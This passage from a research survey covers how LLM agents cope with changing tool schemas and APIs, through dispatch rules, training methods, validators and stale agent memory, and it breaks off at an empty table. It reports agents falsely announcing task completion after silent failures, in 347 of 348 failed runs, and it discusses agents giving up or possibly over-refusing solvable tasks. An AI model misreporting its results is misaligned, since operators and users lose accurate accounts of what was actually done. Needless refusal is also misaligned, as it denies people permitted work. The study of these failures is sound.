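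Kim and Kang reproduced this with the official releases, using local recorders to avoid creating real repositories. In one test, a program distributed calls at random between two copies of each release. Every call that the model had written from the newer description requested a public repository if it reached an older copy. The same happened to every waiting call when they replaced all copies of the newer release with the older one.

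Another test gave a hosted OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-sol, an invented tool whose default recipient changed while calls were waiting for approval. All 12 calls went to the new recipient, although the server had sent a notice that its tool list had changed. The host had kept each call as the model wrote it and did not ask the model to reconsider it.

The proposed remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, stores the description and the exact release with each call. The call goes to that release while it is available. When the model writes the call, the system can also approve one replacement release. It checks a summary, prepared from the replacement's source code, of what that release would do with the call's arguments, and approves the replacement only if every effect stays within what the call permits. The replacement may run the call only after the original release has fully retired, and a final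 check confirms that the right software is about to execute it. If no approved release is available, the system rejects the call and the model must write a new one.

The team compared this with simpler rules for calls that were waiting when version 1.4 was retired, leaving only version 1.3. Half of the calls explicitly requested a private repository, and the other half did not specify visibility.

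| Rule for waiting calls | Explicitly private | Visibility left out |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original release may run them | 0 of 3 ran | 0 of 3 ran |
| Reject them all | 0 of 3 ran | 0 of 3 ran |
| Let the other release run them all | 3 of 3 ran | 3 of 3 ran and asked for public repositories |
| Check each call | 3 of 3 ran | 0 of 3 ran |

The source-code analysis handled 29 of 32 official releases of four MCP servers without adjustment. The other three, all from DBHub, had reorganised their code, so the system referred them to a person. On a single machine, the stored records and the final check added less than a millisecond per call. Across several machines, the median delay was about 10 milliseconds when calls came one at a time. With 32 calls at once, the system handled 62.7 percent as many requests as an unprotected one.

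This approach suits an operator who controls the host and can inspect the server's code, because somebody first has to review how each tool works and which effects matter. A customer of a commercial payments API usually can't see that code. The check also covers only the time between writing a call and running it. If an agent writes a new call today to refund $25, relying on a note that refunds are in dollars, the system will deliver it to the current release, which will pay the customer 25 cents.

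## Experiments that train agents on changing schemas

Training on changed tools helps small models cope with later changes. The clearest evidence comes from an 8-billion-parameter model. After training on fixed tools, it answered 70.2 percent of easy questions correctly with those tools, but 20.4 percent after changes not included in its training. After training on a server whose tools had changed, it answered 66.7 percent correctly with the original tools and 61.6 percent after the unfamiliar changes. The benefit is largest when a new change produces the same kind of error message as the changes in training, and the training gives no benefit for some kinds of change.

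### ToolEVO: an old prompt and a changed server

Chen and colleagues' ToolEVO was the first method to address this problem directly. The team started from ToolQA, a set of questions that a model answers by calling tools, and had GPT-4 randomly change the tools' names, parameters and response formats. GPT-4 did this twice, giving three versions of the tools: the original, one with changes used in training, and one with new changes kept for testing. The resulting benchmark, ToolQA-D, covers seven datasets and has 700 easy and 730 hard test questions.

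The prompt always describes the original tools and includes three worked examples of their use. Only the server changes, so the agent gets no advance notice of any change. Changes to names and parameters do cause errors, however, and the error message for a removed tool recommends the new one.

To collect training examples, ToolEVO uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many continuations of a task and spends more effort on the promising ones. Each branch of the tree is one possible series of tool calls, and the search repeats four steps:

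1. Starting from the question, it follows the most promising branch to its end.
2. The model writes several possible next steps, each with some reasoning and a tool call, and the server replies.
3. The model continues from one of these steps to a final answer. ToolEVO stores the intermediate steps so that later rounds can reuse them.
4. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The search adds this result to the running average of every step that led to it.

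To decide which branch is promising, the search scores each action a in situation s as

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the action's average result so far, P is the probability the model gives it, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. N(s) counts visits to the situation and N(s, a) counts tries of the action. Suppose c is 1, the search has visited a situation four times, and the model gives the old call a probability of 0.8 and another call 0.1. The old call has been tried three times and led to a wrong answer each time, and the other call hasn't been tried. The old call scores −1 + 0.8 × 2 / 4 = −0.6 and the other scores 0 + 0.1 × 2 / 1 = 0.2. The search therefore tries the other call next, although the model gives it a much lower probability.

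When a call fails, ToolEVO keeps the error in the context and prompts the same model to work out the cause and try again, a step called self-reflection. Some earlier search methods instead stopped or backtracked. Once a new tool works, the model can call `UpdateTool` to add a description of it to the prompt.

In the refund shop, a run could begin with the model calling `create_refund` and getting a notice to use `issue_refund` instead. The model tries `issue_refund` with `amount`, gets a parameter error, and succeeds with `refund_amount`. It records both new names, so its next refund needs only one call.

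Chen and colleagues collected about 30,000 runs in this way. In the last stage, they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the models on the successful runs, which contain mistakes and recoveries. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on runs that the same search had collected from the unchanged server, so the main difference between the two training sets is whether the server had changed.

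The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Easy, original | Easy, training changes | Easy, new changes | Hard, original | Hard, training changes | Hard, new changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, no extra training | 35.5 | 31.5 | 10.7 | 14.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama3-8B, fixed tools | 70.2 | 37.2 | 20.4 | 29.5 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama3-8B, ToolEVO | 66.7 | 66.2 | 61.6 | 30.3 | 28.9 | 28.3 |
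| Qwen2-7B, no extra training | 48.2 | 41.5 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 13.5 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, fixed tools | 68.8 | 40.8 | 47.8 | 30.8 | 17.3 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2-7B, ToolEVO | 70.7 | 68.7 | 65.3 | 31.5 | 32.1 | 27.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no extra training | 65.2 | 63.5 | 60.2 | 45.3 | 35.0 | 32.1 |

Models trained with ToolEVO lost little accuracy on the original tools, even though the training server never ran them. Compared with training on fixed tools, Llama3 scored 3.5 points lower on the easy questions, Qwen2 scored 1.9 points higher, and both scored slightly higher on the hard ones.

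Chen and colleagues write that training on fixed tools gives a model "stereotypes" about how tools work. On average, such training mostly failed to carry over to changed tools, but it did not usually make the models worse than before. With the new changes, both models still scored higher after training on fixed tools than with no extra training. On some collections, however, the training lowered scores. On the easy questions in the Coffee collection, it brought Llama3 to 100 percent with the original tools, but with the training changes it lowered the model's score from 44 percent to 14 percent. The ToolEVO version scored 88 percent on all three versions of the tools.

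Without special training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well with changed tools on the easy questions as the small models did after ToolEVO training. A sufficiently capable model can evidently follow a notice to use another tool. But on the hard questions, Claude lost 13 points with the new changes, while Llama3 with ToolEVO lost two.

### Which parts of ToolEVO matter

Chen and colleagues retested Llama3-8B on the new changes after removing parts of the method. Without `UpdateTool`, accuracy fell from 61.6 to 55.4 percent on the easy questions and from 28.3 to 21.9 percent on the hard ones. Without self-reflection after ordinary call errors, it fell to 41.7 and 15.5 percent, so learning to correct a failed call mattered more than learning to record the correction.

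The model without that kind of self-reflection could still reflect on deprecation notices, and it scored about twice as high on the easy questions as the model trained on fixed tools. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning to follow these notices.

In a separate analysis, the team changed one feature at a time. Changes to parameters did more harm than changes to tool names, perhaps because a model that recognizes a tool's name overlooks small changes to its parameters. The kind of error may also matter, since calling a removed tool returns a recommendation, but using a wrong parameter may not. The models also had difficulty when the team inserted special characters between the words of a name, as in `Fetch_Agenda_Data`.

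New response formats had little effect except on the hard questions, where they lowered scores noticeably. A model can read the same fact in a different layout. This result doesn't show how models handle a response that looks the same but now gives cents instead of dollars.

### Help that live services may not give

ToolEVO trained each model on a single changed version of the tools, whereas full domain randomization would vary them throughout training. The changes in the test differed in detail from those in training, but GPT-4 wrote both sets, and the server still recommended a replacement for each removed tool. The test mainly shows that an agent can learn to follow such recommendations to tools it has never seen.

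Live services often don't tell callers what to use in place of a deprecated operation. Yasmin and colleagues found that fewer than half of the APIs with deprecated operations always named a replacement. An agent that has learned to rely on a suggested replacement may do much worse when the service returns only "Not found".

Trial and error is also low-risk in ToolQA-D, because the agent looks up answers to questions and a failed lookup changes nothing. If an agent tried a shop's payment tools one by one to find the right one, it could send money to the wrong customer.

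### Adding altered runs to ordinary SFT

Lv and colleagues tried a simpler method on their simulated map service. They had found that SFT on successful runs left a model unable to react to errors, so they replaced part of the training data with altered runs and called the result Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, or PAFT. It needs no tree search and makes three kinds of alteration:

- **Feedback.** A tool returns an unexpected message in the middle of a run, for example that a parameter value is no longer valid or that another tool has taken over. The example then shows the correct next call.
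- **Unsolvable tasks.** A necessary tool fails and no other tool can do its job. The example ends with the agent saying that it can't complete the task.
- **Names and descriptions.** Another model rewrites tool names and documentation with synonyms or adds small irrelevant changes to them.

The default training mixture is 70 percent unaltered data and 30 percent altered data. The model was again Qwen2.5-7B, trained for up to 800 steps.

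The next table gives the results at step 800. The middle three columns show the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unchanged tools, and the last shows how often the model recognised an impossible task.

| Training data | Familiar name, new purpose | Error names another tool | Reversed tools, as labelled | Impossible tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
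| Unaltered runs only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Feedback alterations only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Unsolvable tasks only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Name and description changes only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Each kind of alteration mainly helped with the problem it resembled. Feedback alterations almost eliminated the performance loss when an error named another tool, but did not improve refusals. Examples of unsolvable tasks improved refusals but little else. Recovering from an error and recognising when recovery is impossible seem to be separate skills, at least in this model.

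The share of altered data mattered less. With 20 percent of the data altered, the model's accuracy fell by 6.9, 7.7 and 15.8 percent in the three accuracy tests, and it refused 90.4 percent of the impossible tasks. With 40 percent altered, it did slightly worse on every measure than with 30 percent.

### Problems with the PAFT results

The column for reversed tools seems to contain results from a different test. Lv and colleagues say it covers the test that reversed the order of dependencies between the tools. But the numbers for the model without extra training and for all four checkpoints of ordinary SFT match the detailed results of an experiment that moved the map tasks to a medical setting. That experiment renamed all the tools and kept their dependencies the same. In the detailed results for reversed tools, ordinary SFT at step 800 lost 51.8 percent, not the 28.0 percent shown in the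 column.

If the column does show the medical test, it makes sense that training on new names and descriptions helped so much. It would also mean that PAFT's effect on reversed tools is unknown, which is a serious gap because those tools caused the largest losses for both SFT and RL in the team's earlier experiments.

The values in the first accuracy column match the detailed results for only one of the three tools tested, the adult-ticket tool. Ordinary SFT did worst on that tool, where its accuracy fell from 82.3 to 40.8 percent.

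PAFT may also have lowered accuracy on unchanged tools, but the paper gives no score on those tools for the new models. It also doesn't make clear which score is PAFT's baseline. After 200 steps, PAFT appears to do 28.6 percent better on the changed adult-ticket tool than on unchanged tools, probably because the baseline is the score of ordinary SFT at the same step, which was still only 65.6 percent. If so, PAFT scored about 84 percent on the changed tool at step 200 and 79 percent at step 800.

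This would put PAFT ahead of RL trained on fixed tools, which scored 64.3 percent in the same test. In the medical setting, RL would be ahead, with 87.8 percent to PAFT's score of about 74 percent. RL may therefore get some of the same benefit from the agent's mistakes in training, even when the tools don't change.

Lv and colleagues generated the alterations without using the specific variations in the test set. But training and the tests both included errors that recommended another tool and errors that no tool could get around. Giving a familiar name a new purpose is a better test of generalisation, because PAFT's training only replaced names with synonyms or slightly altered versions. Training on those changes alone cut the loss on that test from 50.4 to 14.9 percent.

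### Whether PAFT agents refuse too often

Lv and colleagues report that the agent refused 99.6 percent of impossible tasks. They did not measure how often it refused tasks it could complete, and the result is impressive only if it still completes those.

The other columns give a rough limit on how often the model refused unnecessarily. Every task in them had a solution, and a refusal counted as a wrong answer. If the model had refused whenever it saw an error, it would have failed badly when an error recommended another tool, but it lost only 5.3 percent in that case.

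A harder case is an error message with no advice when another listed tool could still do the job. An agent trained to stop after fatal errors might give up too early here. Lv and colleagues tested ordinary SFT and RL on this case but did not report results for PAFT, so we can't tell whether the PAFT model looks for alternatives before refusing or simply stops when the message contains no recommendation.

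The live map service that the team used to check its other findings did not cover PAFT either.

### ToolRL-DR: randomizing the tools in RL

Zhou and colleagues come closest to domain randomization in the sense used for robots. Their benchmark, AgentRobustBench, takes 199 single-request tasks from five existing tests and alters them in 22 ways, which gives 3,522 altered tasks. The alterations fall into four groups:

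- Four change the wording of the user's request or of the tools' documentation, for example by adding typing errors.
- Six add confusing tools. In five of these, the new tool has the same name as the correct one.
- Six add misleading names or notes about cost and speed. For example, a tool may have `_Budget` in its name although its description lists a higher cost.
- Six return an error after the agent's first call, such as a timeout or a refused login.

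The team trained with the code and settings of ToolRL, the existing RL recipe, but replaced its roughly 4,000 training examples with altered ones, drawn evenly from the first three groups. A second version mixed altered and unaltered examples about equally. Neither version's training included run-time errors, because the examples were fixed texts with no server to return errors.

All the models in the table have 3 billion parameters and started from Qwen2.5-3B. The figures are percentages of correct calls. The figures for the four groups are derived from the gaps that Zhou and colleagues report.

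| Training | Unaltered | All altered | Wording | Confusing tools | Misleading names and notes | Run-time errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 60.8 | 39.0 | 59.4 | 41.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| SFT, unaltered examples | 59.8 | 26.7 | 57.9 | 41.4 | 15.5 | 2.1 |
| RL, unaltered examples | 63.8 | 40.4 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| RL, half altered | 65.8 | 46.1 | 60.9 | 50.6 | 29.4 | 42.6 |
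| RL, all altered | 64.3 | 46.3 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

Training entirely on altered examples raised accuracy on altered tasks from 40.4 to 46.3 percent, with no measurable loss on unaltered ones. Replacing only half of the examples worked about as well. One training run took only a little over nine hours on two workstation graphics cards.

The gain over RL on unaltered examples is too large to be explained by which tasks happened to be in the test. Chance in training could still explain part of it, because the table has only one trained model per recipe, and the model for unaltered examples was an existing public one.

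Most of the gain came in cases with misleading names and notes. Training roughly doubled accuracy when the wrong tool's name suggested it was cheap or fast, from about 20 percent to between 39 and 46 percent. The model had apparently learned to give less weight to a tool's name and more to its description. An agent needs to do the same when a provider reuses an old name for a new purpose.

Two alterations remained very hard even though training included them. Both shorten the correct tool's name and add a wrong tool under the original name, as if a provider had reused an old name. Accuracy rose only from about 7 percent to between 12 and 14 percent, and no model in the study got more than 22 percent on either alteration. The test itself may be at fault. In the example that Zhou and colleagues print, a user asks for the type of a gene mutation without expressing a preference for a cheap or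 fast tool, so it is unclear why `mut_type.find` should be right and `mutation_type.find` wrong.

### Recovery from errors that training left out

ToolRL-DR reduced the loss from run-time errors by about 27 percent, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, although its training included no such errors. Zhou and colleagues call this their most surprising finding.

This result is less surprising when compared with the model without extra training, which lost only 23.7 points to run-time errors. RL on unaltered examples increased that loss, and the altered examples brought it back to about where it started. Accuracy after these errors was 37.1 percent without extra training, 32.3 percent with unaltered examples and 41.2 percent with altered ones. Part of the benefit of the altered examples therefore came from avoiding the harm done by the usual training.

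SFT on unaltered examples did far more harm, with 2.1 percent accuracy after an error. This agrees with the map study.

The gain came mainly from the model becoming less likely to give up. After RL on unaltered examples, it failed 808 times across the six kinds of error. In 380 of those failures it made no further call, often telling the user to try again later. After RL on altered examples, it failed 702 times, about 240 of them without a further call. Failures with a wrong call rose slightly, from 428 to about 462.

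### A schema-drift test that needs only a retry

One of the run-time errors is called schema drift. The benchmark's overview describes its message as "parameter X no longer valid", but the agent receives a message that the tool's response did not match its declared output schema. The tool list and the correct answer stay the same. To pass, the agent has to make the right call after the error, so if its first call was right, it only has to repeat it.

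Training on altered examples raised accuracy on this test from 38.2 to 45.2 percent, and training on the half-altered set raised it to 49.7 percent. As in the similar Bench2Robust test, these gains show more persistence, not a better ability to find a new field name.

The benchmark scores refused logins the same way. It returns a message that the credentials are invalid or expired, then gives full credit for the original call, which a live service would refuse again.

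Persistence can even lose the shop money. If a refund call times out, the agent may not know whether the shop has already paid, and repeating the call could pay the customer twice. The benchmark has no customer or balance, so it cannot penalise this.

### Why duplicate names did not improve

Training entirely on altered examples barely changed accuracy with confusing tools, even though those examples included the same kinds of confusion. Accuracy was 49.6 percent, compared with 49.5 percent after training on unaltered examples. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a 3-billion-parameter model is too small to tell such tools apart. One 32-billion-parameter model lost no accuracy with confusing tools, but another of the same size lost 12 points, so size alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

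Training may also be the wrong way to solve this problem. A tool call contains a name and arguments, so if two tools share a name, the host has to determine which one receives the call. Zhou and colleagues cite a fault of this kind as their inspiration. OpenAI's software for building agents stopped responding when two MCP servers offered tools with the same name. The developer has to give the tools different names, even if the model reads them well.

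### How far the benefit spreads

Domain randomization is useful only if varied training prepares an agent for changes that nobody simulated. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training a model on altered wording and confusing tools, then testing it on misleading names and notes, which it had not seen in training. Accuracy was 23.0 percent, compared with 18.8 percent after training on unaltered examples. When a training set of the same size included misleading names and notes, accuracy reached 30.3 percent, so the model achieved about a third of this gain without direct practice.

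In both studies, training on related changes helped somewhat, and training on the same kind of change helped more. When PAFT's components were tested separately, altering only the feedback reduced the loss from giving a familiar name a new purpose from 50.4 to 30.1 percent, even though no names were changed in training. Changing names and descriptions reduced it much further.

The box-pushing experiment of Lin and colleagues, in which models trained on varied command names learned to follow new ones, supports the same conclusion. But the puzzle had only four commands, and the models needed to learn just one kind of substitution.

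A builder could instead keep each tool at one version and add many more tools, which should also encourage the agent to read descriptions. None of these three studies compared the two approaches with the same amount of training, so they can't show whether an agent learns more from a changed tool than from an additional one.

A larger model may also help more than special training. Qwen3-14B, without extra training, got 52.9 percent of AgentRobustBench's altered tasks right, compared with 46.3 percent for the best 3-billion-parameter version. But misleading names and notes lowered its score by 46 points, compared with 33 for the smaller model after training on altered examples.

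### Longer tasks and silent changes

The three studies used short tasks and trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, none of them frontier models. The map tasks needed one to six steps, and AgentRobustBench scores a single call, or a second one after an error. An agent that works for hours has more chances to notice a change, but also more chances to build on a mistake before it notices.

The changes in these studies were also set before each task began, so no tool changed partway through a task, when the agent already had a successful call to the old version in its context. That earlier success could make the agent less likely to follow a new description.

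The largest omission in these experiments is silent changes, which return no error. ToolEVO's agent starts to reflect when it gets an error, and PAFT's agent learns to react to an explicit message. ToolRL-DR's training examples contain no replies from a running service. If an agent requests a $25 refund and the call succeeds but the customer gets 25 cents, nothing in these methods prompts the agent to check the customer's balance.

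Training only on changes that produce errors could teach agents to assume that a successful call is a correct one. On ToolEVO's training server, an outdated tool name produces an error, so a successful call is good evidence that the agent has the right tool. An agent that learns this rule will do well on renamed and retired tools, but will have little reason to check a payment that went through in the wrong unit.

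## Tests of safeguards added at run time

Many companies that run agents rent the model, so they can't retrain it on changing tools. But they control the software around it, which can check each call before sending it, have the model correct a bad call, and decide which notes from earlier tasks the model sees. In tests, such safeguards catch malformed calls with modest overhead. They are much worse at catching well-formed calls whose meaning has changed, and an agent's own notes can make such calls more likely.

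### Repairing invalid calls

SchemaShield-Lite, a repair method by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, needs no training. Suppose the shop has renamed `amount` to `refund_amount` and updated the schema, but an example in the tool's description still has the old name. If the model copies the example, SchemaShield-Lite handles the call as follows:

1. A validator compares the call with the current schema and lists the errors, in this case that the required field `refund_amount` is missing.
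2. If the call doesn't name a tool, the model first has to choose one from its tool list.
3. The model receives the conversation, a short summary of the tool, the failed call and the list of errors. It gets one attempt to write a corrected call.

A call that passes the validator goes through unchanged.

The team tested repair with Qwen3.5-9B on 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, where the agent has to pick out a request from a conversation among several people, and on 200 from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). They put outdated examples into tool descriptions, renamed parameters and added similar tools, making heavier changes on BFCL. Under these changes, repair raised accuracy from 71.7 to 81.3 percent on DICE-BENCH and from 58.0 to 80.5 percent on BFCL, and it never broke a call that had been correct.

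A separate set of runs compared SchemaShield-Lite with simpler methods.

| Method | DICE | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| Same prompt again | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Told that the call was invalid, with a list of tool names | 75.3% | 62.5% |
| SchemaShield-Lite | 81.3% | 79.5% |

Repeating the same prompt is a weak comparison because the team set the model to choose its most probable output, so a second attempt mostly repeats the first. The third row is a fairer comparison, and SchemaShield-Lite still did much better, so the specific list of errors seems to matter.

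Some of the gain came from correcting ordinary mistakes, not from handling changed tools. Repair solved 29 more DICE tasks, but the model had failed 10 of those even with the original tools. The same was true of 12 of the 45 additional tasks solved on BFCL. These corrections are useful, but counting them overstates how well the method handles drift.

The benefit also depends on the model. On BFCL, a larger Qwen3.5 model improved from 63.5 to 84.5 percent, but Llama 4 Scout improved only from 63.5 to 66.5 percent. Llama often left out the tool's name, and in 43 tasks it still hadn't supplied a usable one when asked again. GPT-4o mini lost only 2.5 points to the changes and regained 2 of them, which could be chance. Stronger models make fewer invalid calls, so they probably have less to gain.

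A repair step could also do harm by changing the wrong part of a call, such as the customer's order number. *ContractRL* (2026), which trains a model specifically for repair, guards against this with a program that checks each proposed edit and rejects any that changes a protected part of the call.

### The cost of repair, and the changes that do most harm

SchemaShield-Lite uses extra tokens only when the validator finds an error. It found errors in 16 percent of DICE tasks, which raised total token use by 33 percent, and in 32 percent of BFCL tasks, which raised it by 47 percent. In a BFCL rerun, an ordinary call took 9.3 seconds and a repair added 13.0 seconds. Repair ran in 27 percent of those tasks, so the average added delay was 3.5 seconds.

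A clearer first prompt may provide much of the same benefit. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues put the short tool summary in the first prompt and made no repairs, accuracy on the changed BFCL tools was 81.0 percent, compared with 64.0 percent in a similar run without the summary. But these runs were part of an experiment in which the repair step was told which tool was correct, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the summary also revealed the correct tool.

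The team also made each kind of change separately on DICE:

| Change | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated examples in descriptions | 76.0% | 74.7% | −1.3 points |
| Renamed parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% | −0.7 points |
| One similar tool added | 75.7% | 71.0% | −4.7 points |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | −5.0 points |

The model completed about 2 fewer of the 300 tasks after renaming and 14 fewer with the added tool. Every DICE task originally had only one tool, so adding a second meant the model had to choose between them. An agent that already has 50 tools may see a smaller drop when it gets another.

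Renaming did so little damage because the model was given the new names. These changes were all announced, and the validator had the new schema too. If nobody had updated the schema, the validator would have approved the old call and rejected a correct call in the new form.

Even with a current schema, a validator can't detect a call that is valid but wrong. After the shop switches from dollars to cents, `amount` is still a number and 25 is still allowed. Among tasks that the model had solved before the changes, such calls accounted for only 2 of 22 new failures on DICE and none of 45 on BFCL, but none of the changes altered what a tool or field meant. When the count includes tasks that the model had also failed with the original tools, 22 of 85 wrong calls on DICE and 11 of 84 on BFCL passed the validator.

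### Checking calls against a versioned contract

*ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) extends checks beyond the schema by having the operator write a contract for each approved tool. The contract lists the tool's name, permitted versions, input schema and required permissions. It also states whether the tool can change or delete data and whether a person must confirm the call.

For each call, a program runs ten checks against the contract and returns one of four decisions: allow, warn, hold for review or block. The version check could catch a change that a schema validator would miss. Suppose the refund tool switches to cents in version 2, and the operator updates the contract to permit only that version. A call labelled version 1 would then fail the check, even though an amount such as 25 is valid in both versions. This works only if the call names its version, which ordinary MCP calls don't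 do.

Gupta tested the gate on 45 constructed cases, 35 of them unsafe. The full gate detected all 35, blocking 29, holding 3 for review and issuing warnings for 3. It allowed all 10 safe cases. A schema check alone detected 8 of the unsafe cases. Without the version check, the gate missed only the three cases with the wrong version. The average check took 0.18 milliseconds.

The perfect score shows that the program applies its rules correctly. Gupta wrote the unsafe cases to break those rules, so the score doesn't measure how many real failures the gate would prevent. Ten safe cases are also too few to estimate how often the gate would block legitimate work.

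Several checks rely on the request's description of itself. If that description omits whether the request will change data, for example, the gate skips that check. The gate only returns a decision, which the host has to enforce.

At startup, the gate checks that the operator's copy of the API description matches the approved one. When Gupta edited a copy while the gate was running, the gate's decisions didn't change until a restart. The check also doesn't cover the provider's live service, which can change while the operator's copy stays the same.

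Gupta states that the gate can let a call through when a tool keeps its name, schema and read-only label but the software behind it has started writing records. Kim and Kang's dispatch check examines what the server's code does, but outside customers rarely have that code.

### Why stored notes and skills cause outdated calls

A schema check also doesn't change the agent's memory. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* warns that if an agent ignores API changes, a growing share of its records will be invalid. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such records on six models.

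One set of tests used small calendar and to-do services, each built in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar stored an event's participants in `attendees` and the other in `guests`. An agent completed a task on one version and then received a similar task on the other. When the agent sent the old field, the service ignored it without returning an error and created an event with no participants.

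In one test, the new task depended on information from the earlier one, such as who sat on a review panel. The table shows the percentage of new tasks the agents completed.

| Where the earlier experience was | Service unchanged | Service changed |
|---|---|---|
| In the same conversation | 100 | 47 |
| In a memory file the agent wrote | 99 | 72 |
| In notes retrieved from that file | 96 | 76 |
| In a reusable script with a note | 91 | 61 |

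The agents nearly always remembered the right people but often put them in the wrong field. In a related test, where the tool definition listed the new field or value, agents with outdated experience succeeded 49 percent of the time, while those without experience almost always succeeded. In 347 of the 348 failed runs across the tests with complete documentation, the agent finished by reporting that the task was done.

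More experience made the problem worse. Success after a change fell from 46 percent with one earlier task to 26 percent with ten.

Outdated skills did far less damage in the benchmark by Qiao and colleagues, perhaps because the tools changed in a different way. A call to a tool that no longer exists gives the agent a reason to check the schema again, but Xu and colleagues' services accepted the old calls, so the agent had no such reason. A current schema therefore offers less protection than Qiao and colleagues' benchmark suggests when the agent has old calls to copy and the service accepts them.

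### Version labels, expiry and reading back

One remedy is to label each note with the API version it came from, so that the host could hide notes from other versions or the agent could judge whether a note still applies. Xu and colleagues tested the second approach. Labelling the memory file raised success after a change only from 72 to 77 percent, while adding the current documentation beside the file raised it to 89 percent.

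They also tested several additions to the new task while the earlier task was still in the conversation. The documentation was complete in some tests. In others it gave a field's range but not its meaning, for example that priority runs from 1 to 4 but not whether 1 or 4 is the highest. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed after a change.

| Addition | Complete documentation | Meaning left out |
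|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 23 |
| Version number and update notice | 50 | Not tested |
| Standing instruction to read the documentation | 29 | Not tested |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99 | 25 |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91 | 69 |
| Service returns the stored record after each write | 79 | Not tested |

The standing instruction backfired because the agents followed it in the first task but not in the second. When placed next to the request, the instruction worked almost perfectly if the documentation contained the answer. Reading back the result was the only addition that helped much when the documentation was incomplete. Reading back took 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with about 3 for an agent whose experience was still valid.

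Qwen3.8-Flash read back every result without being told to and nearly always recovered. Three of the other models almost never did, so developers should test for this habit in the model they plan to use.

Expiry would delete notes after a set time. Xu and colleagues did not test it, but their results show when it might pay. With incomplete documentation, agents completed 100 percent of tasks with valid experience, 23 percent with outdated experience and 63 percent with none. If p is the probability that the experience is outdated, deleting it gives better results when

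100(1 − p) + 23p < 63,

or when p is above about 48 percent. Few services change often enough to justify deleting a note after a week.

When the note also holds information that the task needs, deleting it is worse than leaving it outdated. Agents completed 72 percent of such tasks with an outdated memory file and 7 percent without one. It would be better to delete the instructions for calling the tool and keep the names of the review panel.

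An update to memory software can also change how it handles old facts. *StaleBench* (2026) tested two versions of Mem0, a memory library for agents, by giving each a fact and then a newer fact that replaced it. Version 0.1.118 kept only the new fact. Version 2.0.11 kept both and ranked the outdated one first. A developer who upgrades the library could therefore start giving an agent old information without changing anything else.

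### Finding and correcting stale skills

A developer can look for skills that a change has broken instead of deleting skills by age. SkillGuard, the system in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, lists the outside facts that a skill depends on, such as an API address or a required package version, and ignores incidental mentions, such as a version number in a comment. It then checks the listed facts against known changes or live sources.

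With the best of five models, SkillGuard found 76 percent of known changes and raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed. With the weakest, it found 24 percent. Scanning 49 real skills without a list of changes was harder. SkillGuard found 12 of the 22 skills already labelled as stale and flagged two others that later turned out to be stale.

When told only that a skill was stale, a model fixed it in 10 percent of cases. That rose to 78 percent when the model was also told which assumption had broken and where. A fix counted if the new value was present and the old one was gone, so these figures don't show that the repaired skills worked. SkillGuard did less well when a change affected more than one value. It missed at least a third of schema changes and repaired none of three skills with outdated login methods.

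*Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the complete code changes from 105 software releases and asked them to update the skills written for the previous release. A typical set of skills had 92 outdated lines. GPT-5.4 changed 75 percent of the outdated lines on average, but only 56 percent of the lines it changed were outdated. MiniMax-M2.5 was more selective but changed only 23 percent of the outdated lines. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 69.7 percent on a measure that combines selectivity with the share of outdated lines changed.

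This measure penalises even a harmless rewording of a valid line, so it may understate how useful the updates were. Duan and colleagues did not test whether agents worked better with the updated skills. Users of a private web service would have a harder job, because they don't see its code changes.

### Documentation that agents revise

Agents can also record what they learn in the tool descriptions, where other agents will see it. ToolObserver, the method in *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), can start with no documentation. Agents try the tools, then a separate model looks for patterns in the records of those attempts and rewrites the descriptions, and the cycle repeats. *I-PTC* (2026) describes a simpler process. After each batch of tasks, a program collects API errors and the code that caused them. A model then writes one or two sentences of advice for each affected operation, much as ToolEVO's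 agent updates its own prompt.

After the refund field is renamed and the first few calls fail, such a system could add "use `refund_amount`, not `amount`", and later agents would avoid the error. But a switch to cents would produce no error for the *I-PTC* process to learn from. *JTPRO* (2026) revises descriptions when an agent's answer is marked wrong, so it could in principle detect the switch, but only if somebody notices that the customer received 25 cents and marks the refund as a failure.

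Revised documentation can become outdated too. The rules in *JTPRO* require the model to keep earlier instructions drawn from examples unless new feedback directly contradicts them. An outdated note that refunds are in dollars would therefore stay until a failure exposed it. The prompt in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) instead lets the model replace the whole description. This makes old advice easier to remove, but if the host keeps showing the rewritten text, agents could miss the provider's next update.

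### The safeguards compared on the refund tool

Version pinning means continuing to request one version of an API after newer ones appear. The table compares it with validation and with training on changing tools. "Measured" means an experiment tested a similar change, and "reasoned" means the entry follows from how the safeguard works. The validation entries are for a validator that has the current schema.

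| Change | Version pinning | Validation and repair | Training on changing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
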